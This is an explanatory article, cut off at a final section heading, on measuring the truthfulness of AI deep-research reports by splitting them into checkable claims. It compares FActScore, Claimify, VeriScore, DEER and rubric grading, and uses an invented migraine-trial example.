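# Breaking AI research reports into checkable claims to measure their truthfulness

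## AI research reports and the idea of checking them claim by claim

A deep research tool is an AI system that takes a question, searches the web, reads many sources and writes a long report with citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) dates the release of Google's Gemini Deep Research to late 2024 and OpenAI's version to February 2025. Claim-by-claim checking is one way to measure how truthful such reports are. An evaluator splits the report into separate statements, judges each one against evidence, and calculates the share that the evidence supports. Researchers first split texts this way to score summaries. In 2023, researchers adapted the method to measure factual accuracy, using biographies written by chatbots.

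### What the tool does and what it produces

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of a deep research tool as three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a ranked list of titles, web addresses and snippets, and a fetch returns the text of one page. After each step, the language model decides what to look for next, which page to open, and whether it has enough evidence to stop. The fetched pages form a pool of evidence, and the model writes the report from the question and that pool.

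Agents vary widely in how much they read for a report. *RubricAtlas* (2026), a comparison of ten agents, found that Claude made 53 searches and 50 page reads per report, while Gemini made 13 searches and 5 page reads. A citation doesn't show that the agent read the page. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, found that one system, GPT Luna 5.6 with web search, opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

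The reports are long. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 systems the same 144 research questions. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research averaged 5,298 words per report and Perplexity's tool 8,987, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a general model with web search switched on, averaged 1,523.

The number of claims in a report of that size depends on how finely one splits the text. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) reports averages ranging from 25 checkable statements per report for DeepSeek's tool to 87 for Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In *DEER*, by Han, Kim and colleagues (2025), human annotators found about 7 claims per paragraph, which would put a forty-paragraph report near 290. The chatbot biographies of 2023 contained one fact for every four or five words. At that density a 5,300-word report would contain about 1,200, but this is probably too high, since biographies have more dates and places per sentence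 than analysis does. A fair guess is hundreds of claims for a full list, and dozens for a list of only the statements an evaluator thinks worth checking.

Many of these claims have no citation of their own. Han and colleagues illustrate this with a passage on solar cells. The first sentence, on laboratory efficiencies above 45%, has a citation. The next sentence, which attributes the gain to the layering of semiconductor materials, has none because it relies on the citation before it. A later claim, that the panels survived a Category 4 hurricane, has no source anywhere in the report, so a reader who checks only the cited claims will miss it.

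All this matters more because people don't treat the reports as drafts. Singha Roy and colleagues describe the reports as fluent, well organized and densely cited, and observe that users increasingly read them in place of the underlying literature. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue that the open question has moved from whether an agent can finish a research task to whether anyone can verify its claims.

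### An invented example

The trial, the drug and the figures below are invented, and later sections return to them. A user asks a deep research tool about a new migraine drug, and the report contains this passage:

> The 2024 Halden trial enrolled 412 adults with migraine. The drug cut monthly migraine days by 30%, so it should be the first treatment offered.

The passage cites the trial's published results, which confirm the year and the enrolment. But the 30% fall occurred among 120 patients with chronic migraine, and the fall across all participants was 8%.

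### Truthfulness and its neighbours

One objection to the passage is that it isn't truthful. *Truthful AI* (Evans and colleagues, 2021) defines that word fairly precisely. A truthful system avoids stating falsehoods, while an honest system asserts only what it believes. In a separate post on the Alignment Forum, Owain Evans illustrates the difference with a system that believes the Earth is flat. That system would be honest in saying the Earth is flat, even though the claim is false. It could also say the Earth is round because its training rewarded that answer, which would be truthful but not honest.

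In the migraine case, the tool may have confused the result for 120 patients with the result of the whole trial, which would make its sentence false but honest. Or it may have registered the 8% and left it out, which would make the same false sentence dishonest. A large part of the case for measuring truthfulness is that an evaluator can compare a sentence with the world, whereas nobody has a settled method for determining what an AI system believes, or even a settled account of what it would mean for one to believe something. Evans and colleagues even define AI "lies" without reference to belief, as falsehoods that a selection process actively favours.

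They also distinguish narrow truthfulness, which means only avoiding false statements, from a broader kind that includes not misleading people. Counting true and false claims measures the narrow kind fairly directly but the broad kind only in part. A system can be truthful in the narrow sense by never answering, so Evans adds that truthful systems are most useful when they are also knowledgeable and candid. He relates truthfulness to what language researchers call "factuality" or "factual accuracy", the terms used in most of the work on deep research tools.

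A claim can also be judged on whether it is faithful to its source, meaning that the cited page supports it, whether or not the page is right. If the trial's publisher had misprinted 421 participants as 412, the first sentence of the report would be faithful but false. A claim can also be true but cite a page that doesn't contain it. *CompareDR* (2026) therefore requires two verdicts for each claim. The AI judge decides whether the claim is faithful using only the sources the report originally cited, and whether it is true using all the evidence collected. The judge must also preserve conditions, dates and denominators, so a page that merely mentions "30%" wouldn't be enough to support the migraine claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* concerns a more basic failure, citations to web pages that don't exist.

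Evaluators often call a claim "supported" rather than "true", meaning that the evidence they consulted backs it up. If that evidence is wrong or limited, a supported claim can be false and an unsupported one can be true.

A report's overall quality also depends on its coverage, organization, insight, and whether it answers the question, so a tool can rank high on quality and low on accuracy, or the reverse. *MiroEval* (MiroMind Team, 2026) scored 13 tools on 70 text-only tasks. Kimi-K2.5 Deep Research had the highest quality score of any tool from outside MiroMind, at 75.7 out of 100, but came third from last on factual accuracy, at 65.4. Manus had the lowest quality score, at 55.4, but was in the upper half on accuracy, at 72.6. MiroMind builds some of the tools in the comparison, so the top of its ranking should be read with some caution, but Kimi and Manus are other companies' products.

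### Extract, check, combine

Claim-level evaluation has three steps. The first is claim extraction, which turns the text into a list of statements that someone can judge one at a time. Many methods aim for atomic claims, each of which states a single fact. Under the extraction instructions in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), claims must be indivisible, keep their meaning, be verifiable and make sense without the surrounding text. The instructions allow splits only between truly parallel elements, and forbid splits that would separate a clause from its subject.

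The migraine passage yields four claims. Each names the trial or the drug in full, because "the drug" means nothing on its own.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The Halden trial took place in 2024. | True |
| The Halden trial enrolled 412 adults with migraine. | True |
| The drug tested in the Halden trial cut monthly migraine days by 30%. | False as stated: 8% overall, 30% only among 120 patients with chronic migraine |
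| The drug tested in the Halden trial should be the first treatment offered for migraine. | A recommendation, so not simply true or false |

The report used "so" to present the 30% as the reason for the recommendation, but that link is already missing from the list.

In the second step, a verifier, either a person or an AI system, gives each claim a verdict. The MiroMind Team use an AI agent that searches the web, reads any files the user attached, and labels each claim right, wrong, conflicting or unknown. "Conflicting" means that the sources disagree about the claim.

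The third step turns the verdicts into a number. The simplest choice is factual precision, the share of checked claims that are supported. This score depends partly on what the evaluator counts as a claim. The migraine passage scores two out of three, or 67%, if the evaluator sets the recommendation aside, but two out of four, or 50%, if the recommendation counts as an unsupported claim. Some other formulas also penalize omissions.

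### From summaries to biographies

In the early 2000s the Document Understanding Conference, a regular evaluation of summarization systems, scored each summary against a single reference summary written by one person. For each piece of the reference, a judge estimated what percentage of its meaning the new summary expressed, in steps of 20 points. When judges repeated an estimate, they agreed with their earlier answer only 82% of the time. Human-written summaries sometimes scored as low as 0.1, while some machine summaries reached 0.5.

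Nenkova and Passonneau (2004), in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, proposed the Pyramid method instead. They collected several human summaries of the same documents and looked for content that recurred, in units no bigger than a clause. Four summaries of articles about the Lockerbie bombing all stated, in different words, that two Libyans had been accused of it. That unit has weight 4. Three of them dated the indictment to 1991, so that unit has weight 3. Sorting the units by weight gives a pyramid, with the few that everyone included at the top. A new summary's score is

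$$P = \frac{\sum_i i \times D_i}{\text{Max}},$$

where $D_i$ is the number of its units that have weight $i$, and Max is the highest total that a summary with the same number of units could reach. Suppose a pyramid has two units of weight 4 and four of weight 3. The best four-unit summary totals 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14. A summary with one unit of weight 4, two of weight 3 and one that isn't in the pyramid totals 10, and scores 0.71. Six different choices of four units reach the maximum, which fits the observation that people write equally good summaries with different contents.

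The two authors marked up the same texts separately and agreed well (0.81 on a scale where anything above 0.67 counts as good). They also found that a pyramid needs at least five human summaries before the scores become stable. The method showed that people can break prose into small units consistently enough to count them, but it doesn't test truth. It scores a summary by what other summarizers chose to include, so a correct statement that none of them made gets no credit.

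Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, kept the small units and changed the yardstick to a body of reference text. (*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, traces the units back to Nenkova and Passonneau.) Part of their case for going below the sentence is that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, which leaves a judge of whole sentences with no good verdict to give. For a response $y$ containing the set of atomic facts $A_y$, and a knowledge source $C$, the score is

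$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the source supports the fact and 0 when it doesn't, so $f(y)$ is the fraction of facts the source supports. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers. The average excludes refusals, so a model can raise its score by declining hard questions. The score also depends on how the extraction step splits the text into facts.

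For the test, Min and colleagues picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages, ranging from famous to obscure, and asked three systems to write a biography of each. Freelance annotators corrected a machine-generated list of atomic facts for every biography, and a second group checked each fact against English Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography.

| System | Prompts answered | Facts per biography | FActScore |
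|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI (with web search) | 90.7% | 40.8 | 71.5% |

These systems are long out of date, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but some of the patterns are more instructive. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the rarest, and in all three systems facts late in a biography were less reliable than early ones. PerplexityAI attached citations to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so a citation was not a useful sign of accuracy.

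PerplexityAI's score of 71.5% also counts irrelevant facts against it. The annotators had a third label, "irrelevant", for facts that didn't belong in the biography, and the published scores match the label counts only if those facts stay in the denominator. Without them, PerplexityAI scores about 85%. Roughly half of its apparent inaccuracy was off-topic material copied from search results, which is a problem of relevance rather than accuracy.

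Hand-checking doesn't scale, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages for each fact and asks a language model whether the fact is true. For each system, the best variant's overall score was within 2 percentage points of the score from human checkers, but verdicts on individual facts were less reliable. ChatGPT judged single facts better than a smaller model did, but it was sometimes worse at estimating the overall score because it mostly erred by marking unsupported facts as supported, while the smaller model's errors tended to cancel out. The team used the automatic version to score 6,500 biographies by twelve models and by human writers, which they estimate would have cost $26,000 to check by hand. Every model was substantially less accurate than the human writers.

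Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because the assumptions roughly hold there. All three hold less well for the migraine passage. Doctors could argue over the recommendation, the 30% matters far more to a patient than the year of the trial, and a second trial of the same drug might well find something different.

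## What counting true and false claims shows that an overall grade does not

The main alternative to counting claims is to grade the whole report. A judge, often a language model, scores it against a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether the report does what the user asked and whether its analysis is sound. Suppose the migraine report gets 4 out of 5 for its use of evidence. The developer can't tell from the grade which sentence lowered it, and the judge may never have noticed the problem with the 30%.

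### The case for counting

Checking individual claims can show where a report is wrong. In *CompareDR*, an AI judge scores reports against a rubric, and a separate check of claims against their sources can then change the scores, which shows what the check adds. One report compared technologies for removing alcohol from wine. *CompareDR* found that the report used evidence about a system called GoLo to support statements about the equipment and operating conditions of another system, SCC, and the score for evidence fell from 4 to 3. The drop is small, but a developer can look at the passage and source behind it. The check can also raise a score. In another case, it confirmed an explanation of why sending data to a remote endpoint can still use up local memory, and the score rose from 4 to 5. A third task allowed only research from before May 2024. The judge had noticed that one citation lacked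 a month and still gave the report a 4 for keeping to the dates, but the journal's records date the article to 27 September 2024.

Someone else can also repeat the check with the same claim and evidence. Rubric judges often disagree when they try this. In *RubricAtlas*, the agreement between two AI judges on individual questions was at most 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People don't always agree easily about claims either. *DeepFact* (2026) gave PhD-level specialists claims from deep research reports, including some whose answers the researchers already knew. Working without help, the specialists were right on only 60.8% of the claims with known answers.

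A disagreement about whether a claim is true can lead to a corrected verdict. Under the procedure in *DeepFact*, a verifier who disputes an existing verdict has to submit evidence, and an auditor decides whether to change it. After four rounds, accuracy on the known claims reached 90.9%. Two judges who grade a report's analysis 3 and 4 have much less to argue over, and both might be right by their own standards.

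Counting true and false claims also lets evaluators compare systems. *DeepTRACE*, an audit of generative search engines and deep research tools, found citation accuracy between 40% and 80% depending on the system. Evaluators can also sort claims by type, which might show, for example, that a tool is accurate about dates but often wrong about causes.

A developer can also check changes to a single tool this way, by running the same questions before and after an update, comparing the shares of supported claims, and reading the claims that account for the difference. The new version might get enrolment figures right but still report subgroup results as if they applied to everyone. A few reports won't be enough for this comparison, because a difference of five percentage points over a hundred claims could easily be due to chance.

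### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on a stable list of claims. Two evaluators who agree on every fact can still report different percentages if their lists differ, which is why the migraine passage scored either 67% or 50%. Repeated claims can also change the percentage. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an audit of AI answers to cardiology questions. An automatic verifier had compared the answers with European treatment guidelines and rejected claims 606 times. Many of these rejections were repeats of a claim from another run of the same question, and grouping the repeats left 160 claims. Claims that actually contradicted the guidelines made up 47% of the 606 rejections but 37% of the 160 grouped claims.

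Verdicts also have to be reliable, and on this the cardiology audit is discouraging.

| What the auditors found | Rejections |
|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guidelines | 284 |
| The claim agreed with the guidelines, so the verifier was wrong | 235 |
| The claim was correct according to another source, and the guidelines didn't contradict it | 50 |
| The claim followed a different version of the guidelines | 37 |

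Counting every rejection as a hallucination would have given more than twice the real number. The audit covered only rejections, so it doesn't estimate how many false claims the verifier let through. Still, the auditors could find the mistaken rejections because each one concerned a specific claim they could look up. I don't think we should expect this of an overall grade, which provides no list of claims to recheck.

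Finally, the argument assumes that errors occur within single claims. Rasheed and Banerjee (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that the main risk is shifting from isolated factual errors to reports that look scientific but have weak, missing or misleading links between claims and evidence. The word "so" in the migraine passage is a link of this kind, and it disappeared when the passage became a list.

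They add that a careful reader's main effort in checking a report is working out which passage supports which sentence, what the tool ignored and where the evidence conflicts. They propose measuring how much of a report has traceable sources, whether those sources support it, how openly the report shows contradictions, and how much effort an audit takes. Only the first two measures are close to a count of supported claims.

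### Kosmos and its 79.4%

Kosmos, built by the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and an objective from a scientist and spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, searching the literature and developing hypotheses. It then writes reports in which every statement cites either code or a publication. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked expert scientists to judge 102 statements from three of these reports. The scientists found 79.4% of the statements accurate.

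| Kind of statement | What the scientist had to do | Judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Try to reproduce the result with their own code | 85.5% (47 of 55) |
| Literature | Look for support in published work | 82.1% (23 of 28) |
| Synthesis | Decide whether the inference was reasonable, given the report | 57.9% (11 of 19) |

The paper gives only the percentages and the total, but these are the only whole numbers that fit.

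The scientists didn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, which is a strength of the design. They had to reach the answer themselves, so for the data and literature statements the evaluation tested truth more than faithfulness. The selection of reports is weaker, because three reports chosen by the system's developers can't establish the rate of true statements in everything Kosmos writes. Mitchener and colleagues, who developed the system, call the three reports representative, and the instructions told the evaluators that the statements were a random sample.

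The breakdown by type of statement is more useful than the headline figure, and an overall grade of "good" for the three reports would have hidden it. Synthesis statements made up 19 of the 102 statements but 8 of the 21 errors. A report with more synthesis would therefore score worse at the same level of skill. If half its statements were synthesis, about 71% would be correct at these rates. With only 19 synthesis statements, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%, though the gap between synthesis and the other two kinds is probably too large to be due to chance.

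Individual verdicts can also reveal specific bugs in the system. Kosmos reported a very strong negative correlation between carnosine, a small molecule found in the brain, and a measure of fat composition in one group of mice. A scientist redid the analysis, found no significant correlation, and concluded that the system had somehow mixed up the values for some of the animals.

One refuted synthesis statement failed differently. Kosmos found that certain fats made up 31.0% of a class of membrane lipids in cooled mice and 30.0% in mice kept warm, and took this as a sign that the membranes were adapting to cold. The evaluator objected that the untreated mice fell in between and that the difference might be too small to matter, but also wrote that there wasn't enough information to tell. "Refuted" therefore covers both claims that are wrong and claims that nobody has established. The synthesis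 rate also measures something narrower than truth, because evaluators were told to assume that the context they received was correct.

Each discovery that Kosmos writes up contains about 25 claims. At an accuracy rate of 79.4%, roughly five would be inaccurate. Whether those errors ruin the discovery depends on which claims are wrong, which the accuracy rate doesn't show.

### Three hypotheses and some random genes

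Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, tested whole hypotheses instead of statements. They took three radiation biology hypotheses that Kosmos had generated and checked whether randomly chosen genes would have done just as well in each.

The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair machinery would respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that switches on protective genes. Nusrat and Nusrat averaged the activity of the five repair genes Kosmos had specified and compared it with the p53 response in four cell lines. The correlation was −0.40, slightly in the wrong direction. They then drew 10,000 random sets of five genes, and 75.6% of them gave a correlation at least that strong in either direction. They call the hypothesis refuted, which is a bit too strong. With four cell lines, even a perfect ordering would occur by chance about one time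 in twelve, so the data could hardly have confirmed the hypothesis either.

Kosmos had also proposed that two genes, OGT and CDO1, predict how breast cancer cells respond to radiation. Across 16 cell lines, OGT had a correlation of 0.23 with radiation response, which 34.1% of random genes matched. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70, which only 0.39% matched. Nusrat and Nusrat count CDO1 as the clear success of the three tests. I am more cautious, because 0.39% of 10,000 genes is 39 genes. If Kosmos found CDO1 by searching through thousands of candidates, the search would have turned up a correlation of roughly this strength by chance. Nusrat and Nusrat used the same dataset as Kosmos, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

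The last hypothesis was that the activity of 12 genes predicts whether prostate cancer returns after treatment. Using these genes to rank 248 patients by how soon they would relapse gave a score of 0.613, where 0.5 is guessing, and fewer than 2% of random 12-gene sets scored higher. But 37% of the random sets were linked to at least as large a difference in risk. Nusrat and Nusrat call this case ambiguous.

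The share of accurate statements in a report can miss problems like these. A report could correctly state the correlation, the number of cell lines and the names of the genes, but leave out a comparison with random genes that shows the finding is worthless. This measure also gives the central hypothesis the same weight as a sample size.

However, a count of hypotheses also depends on how the list is drawn up. There is one success in three if CDO1 stands for the whole breast cancer hypothesis, one in four if OGT counts separately, and none in three if both genes had to work.

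### What rubrics catch and what they miss

A rubric can cover some of what is lost when a report is broken into a list of claims. The criteria in *RubricAtlas* cover the steps of an inference, overstated causal claims and the handling of conflicting evidence. A judge using them could object to the migraine report concluding from one trial that a treatment should be the first choice, even if the 30% figure were right. A rubric can also include criteria on side effects or existing drugs, which the report never mentions and which checking its claims would therefore miss.

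*ResearchRubrics*, which took over 2,800 hours of human work, pairs research prompts with more than 2,500 criteria written by experts. Leading tools, including Google's and OpenAI's, met less than 68% of the criteria on average. They fell short mainly because they missed context the user had left implicit and reasoned poorly about the information they had found, both of which a tool could do without writing a false sentence.

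A rubric with criteria that specific starts to resemble a list of claims. But experts write a rubric from what a report ought to contain, which makes it better for finding omissions, whereas claim extraction starts from what the report does contain, which makes it better for finding false statements that nobody anticipated. The choice of criteria matters a great deal, as does the choice of claims. When *RubricAtlas* kept only the questions that a task's own expert report supported, the top-ranked agent changed on 50% of tasks and the top three changed on 76%. *RubricAtlas* therefore focuses on averages over many tasks.

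Rubrics do badly at checking a report against outside facts. The judge in *RubricAtlas* has no web access, so it can tell whether an argument is coherent but can't open the trial's results and find the 8%. The migraine passage looks well supported to a judge who sees only the text, because it has a year, a sample size, a percentage and a citation.

If an update made a tool leave out contrary evidence or attribute claims to the wrong sources, a judge like this could give the same scores as before, and a developer watching only those scores would have no reason to investigate. In claim checking, a verifier who opens the cited source can catch a misattributed claim, but to catch an omission someone has to compare the report with the evidence that was available.

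Some evaluators use both methods. Han and colleagues grade reports on dimensions such as request fulfilment, analytical soundness and structural coherence, and separately check claims and the quality of the references. Using both makes sense as long as the results are reported separately. If an evaluator averages them into one number, good structure can offset false claims, and the developer has to guess what went wrong.

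### Scoring everything in a "pedantic mode"

One proposal extends claim counting from research reports to AI systems in general. Evaluators would score a system in a "pedantic mode", on every claim they can attribute to it, on the grounds that developers improve what someone measures. Each small false detail would lower this score, which would give developers a reason to remove errors that barely affect a published grade for overall helpfulness.

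I find the reasoning about the direction of the pressure convincing, but developers can also improve a number in ways nobody wanted. The easiest way to make fewer false claims is to make fewer claims, starting by dropping the risky ones. If Kosmos had left out all 19 of its synthesis statements, its accuracy would have risen from 79% to 84%, but the scientists would have received a list of results with no explanation of what they meant.

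## Turning a report into a list of claims

Many sentences in a report make sense only in context. In most current methods of claim extraction, a language model goes through the text sentence by sentence. It has to pick out the sentences that state something checkable, settle what the ambiguous ones mean, split those that make several claims, and rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, which is called decontextualization. If the model gets any of this wrong, the verifier may judge a claim the report doesn't make.

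### How Claimify extracts claims

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a method developed at Microsoft Research. Claimify takes a user's question and a model's answer, splits the answer into sentences, and passes each one to a language model with some of the surrounding text.

In the first stage, selection, the model keeps each sentence as it is, rewrites it without its unverifiable parts, or labels it as containing nothing verifiable, in which case Claimify discards it.

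The second stage deals with ambiguity. "They will update the policy next year" leaves open who "they" are, which policy they mean and which year. Grammar can also create ambiguity. A sentence crediting AI with advancing renewable energy and sustainable farming at two companies could mean that each company did both or that each did one. Analytical writing often leaves unclear whose view is being given. If a sentence describes a man emphasizing the support he received, "highlighting the importance of mentorship", the remark about mentorship could be his or the writer's.

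Claimify resolves an ambiguity only if readers who had seen the question and the nearby sentences would probably agree on the meaning. They would agree if, for example, the text had explained that one company builds solar panels and the other saves water on farms. If the text had only called both companies environmental pioneers, readers wouldn't agree, so Claimify would drop the whole sentence, including any clear parts. It dropped between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences this way, depending on the language model. This avoids verdicts based on guesses about meaning, but it also means that a tool isn't penalized for writing vaguely.

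In the last stage, the model splits the clarified sentence into claims and adds missing context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets mark the words the model inferred, because these are less reliable than the words of the sentence.

The migraine passage would probably go through these stages as follows.

| Stage | "The 2024 Halden trial enrolled 412 adults with migraine." | "The drug cut monthly migraine days by 30%, so it should be the first treatment offered." |
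|---|---|---|
| Selection | Kept whole | Recommendation removed |
| Disambiguation | Nothing to resolve | "The drug" identified from the question and the first sentence |
| Splitting and adding context | The Halden trial took place in 2024. The Halden trial enrolled 412 adults with migraine. | The drug [tested in the Halden trial] cut monthly migraine days by 30%. |

The last claim still leaves out which patients had the 30% fall. No phrase in it has two meanings, so the disambiguation stage won't flag it. Metropolitansky and Larson acknowledge the same weakness for dates. "The unemployment rate decreased in California" can't be checked without a time period, but Claimify may keep it, and dropping every such sentence would leave much less to check. In the migraine case, the verdict depends on the missing detail. If the model adds "[among the trial's 412 participants]", a verifier will find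 the 8% and reject the claim. Otherwise, a verifier who happens to open the results for the 120 patients with chronic migraine will find 30% and accept it.

### Measuring the quality of extraction

Metropolitansky and Larson judge a list of claims by three measures. The first is entailment, which means the claim must be true if the source text is true.

The second is coverage, which means that the list should include the verifiable information in the text and leave out the rest. They measure this by breaking each sentence into elements. "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" has three elements: the flag is iconic, it has 50 stars, and it has 13 stripes. Only the last two are verifiable. A method that extracts "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes" correctly treats the sentence as checkable, but it keeps the opinion and loses both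 numbers.

The third measure, decontextualization, departs from earlier work, which asked people whether a claim looked complete. The claim that John Smith supports government regulation looks complete, but if he said so on a podcast about electric vehicles, a search might show that he opposes regulating AI, and a verifier would wrongly reject the claim. A claim that "the court" secured Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount looks incomplete, even though only one court fits that description.

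They therefore test whether the missing context changes the result. For each claim $c$, a language model writes a version $c_{max}$ with as much context as possible. An automatic verifier then searches for evidence on each version separately. The claim fails if one version is supported and the other isn't. It also fails if both are supported but the evidence found for $c$ doesn't support $c_{max}$. For example, a sentence might describe Stephen Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, while the extracted claim says only that Miller "has been described as an architect". A search could find a page about a different Miller who designs buildings, which would support the extracted claim but not the version with full context.

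Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, in which human annotators had marked 63% of the sentences as containing a factual claim. They compared it with five other methods. Two only classify sentences, while VeriScore, DnD and SAFE extract claims, as Claimify does. VeriScore comes from *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024). DnD, from *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024), splits and decontextualizes in a single step. SAFE adapts FActScore and rewrites vague claims in a separate step.

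| Method | Claims tested | Entailed by the source | Verifiable elements captured | Unverifiable elements left out | Passed the context test (Google Search) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

Of the four methods, Claimify best balances capturing verifiable content with leaving out the rest. From the same answers, the longest list of claims is nearly four times as long as the shortest. This difference matters because factual precision is calculated by dividing by the number of claims.

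Roughly a fifth of the claims fail the context test, whichever method produced them. For 11.5% of Claimify's claims, restoring the context changed the verdict, and for another 7.9% the evidence supported the short version of the claim but not the full one.

Metropolitansky and Larson also removed Claimify's stages one at a time. They measured coverage with an F1 score, which is 100 when nothing is omitted or wrongly included. The score fell from 83.7 to 54.4 without the selection stage and to 75.9 without the disambiguation stage. Neither removal significantly changed the results of the context test, so it isn't clear that disambiguation helps with the kind of missing detail that matters in the migraine passage.

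The researchers who reported these results also designed the method and the measures, and a language model did most of the grading. They reviewed 80 sentences by hand and agreed with 97% of the coverage labels. The element-level figures leave out the 19% of sentences where the model and the human annotators disagreed about whether there was anything to verify. Those sentences are probably the hardest to extract claims from, so the coverage figures may be somewhat too high.

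### VeriScore and the case for a shorter list

Song and colleagues designed VeriScore because they thought earlier methods extracted too much. SAFE had split a sentence about a museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". It also extracted "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better". Trivial claims are almost always true, so they raise a score. Opinions and personal stories lower it if the verifier marks them as unsupported.

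VeriScore extracts only claims about a single event or state, including details such as time and place that identify it. It therefore keeps "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" as one claim, although three parts of it could each be wrong. The model reads up to three sentences before the current one and one after, so it can replace pronouns as it extracts claims. VeriScore ignores advice, fiction and opinion, so it too would drop the recommendation in the migraine passage.

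The number of claims then varies with the kind of text, as it should. GPT-4's answers yielded 0.03 claims per sentence when it was asked to write a story, 1.71 when asked to explain something to a layperson, and 2.31 when asked to continue a non-fiction book.

Three people compared VeriScore's lists with SAFE's and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. This seems to conflict with Metropolitansky and Larson's finding that VeriScore misses 44% of the verifiable elements. The two studies used different texts and models, but the difference may also arise partly because people comparing lists notice a trivial claim like "3.2 is a number" more easily than a missing claim, which they can find only by going back to the text. Omissions are probably a more serious problem than trivial claims when scoring a research report, because a false claim left off the list can't lower the score.

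VeriScore is also slow. *VeriFastScore* (2025), which introduces a faster version, reports that VeriScore takes about 100 seconds and 60 calls to models and search engines to check an average answer of 14 sentences. At that rate, a research report of 250 sentences would take about half an hour and over a thousand calls.

### What long reports add

In a long report, a claim and its source can also be several paragraphs apart, which is rarely a problem in short answers. *DEER*, the evaluation by Han and colleagues that found hundreds of claims in a typical report, handles this by sorting claims into six types. The extracting model is given the whole report but works through it 20 sentences at a time, which keeps the cost down.

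| Type | Description | Checked against sources? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Has its own citation | Yes |
| B | Has no citation, but relies on a source cited in the same paragraph | Yes |
| C | Has no citation, but relies on a source cited in an earlier paragraph | Yes |
| D | Repeats or summarizes the report's own content | No |
| E | Needs no citation, for example because it is common knowledge | No |
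| F | Needs a source, but the report gives none | No |

For types B and C, *DEER* traces the claim back to its source. The model first identifies the earlier sentences that a sentence $s_i$ depends on for its meaning, written $R(s_i)$. The sources to check are then

$$V(s_i) = C(s_i) \cup \bigcup_{k \in R(s_i)} C(s_k),$$

where $C(s)$ is the set of citations attached to a sentence. In other words, a sentence keeps its own citations and inherits those of the sentences it builds on. In the solar cell example, the second paragraph begins by predicting that the higher efficiency will reduce the land that solar farms need. It has no citation, but "the higher efficiency" refers to the laboratory result in the first paragraph, so the prediction inherits that source.

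The verifier still has to check whether an inherited source supports the claim, since the source may cover efficiency but not land. Han and colleagues argue that this check makes the system robust to wrong links, because a wrong source is unlikely to support the claim. That protects against false approval, but a wrong link can still cause a false rejection if a different source in the report supports the claim.

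In the reports examined, only 62.5% of the claims of types A to C had their own citation. Tracing raised the share that a verifier could check to about 91%. On 131 claims of types B and C, about 71% of the citations the model recovered were correct. A simpler method, which collects every citation within a fixed distance of the claim, found up to 93% of the correct citations but also many more irrelevant ones.

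Type F is a weak point. It includes the claim that the solar panels survived a Category 4 hurricane, which *DEER* doesn't send to the verifier because there is no cited page to compare it with. A verifier with a search engine could still investigate the claim, and fabrications seem likely among claims without any source.

To measure how accurately models extract claims, annotators listed and classified 728 claims from two reports. The models found between 90.7% and 96.3% of these claims, depending on the model and the number of sentences per batch. They were much worse at classifying them, with F1 scores between 59 and 69 for the six types and between 79 and 81 for separating types A to C from D to F. Separating these two groups matters more because it determines which claims go to the verifier. The recommendation in the migraine passage shows why classification is hard. It could be the report's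 own conclusion or a type B claim that relies on the trial cited just before it.

The figures for finding claims are also a little high, because an annotator's claim counts as found if its content appears anywhere among the claims extracted from the same passage, even if the model merged it with another. The version that Han and colleagues chose for large-scale use found 90.7% of the claims but produced only 5.2 per paragraph, 28% fewer than the annotators' 7.2. That difference could noticeably change a score based on counting claims. Two reports are also a small sample for a method meant to work across 13 fields.

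### Asking the tool for its claims directly

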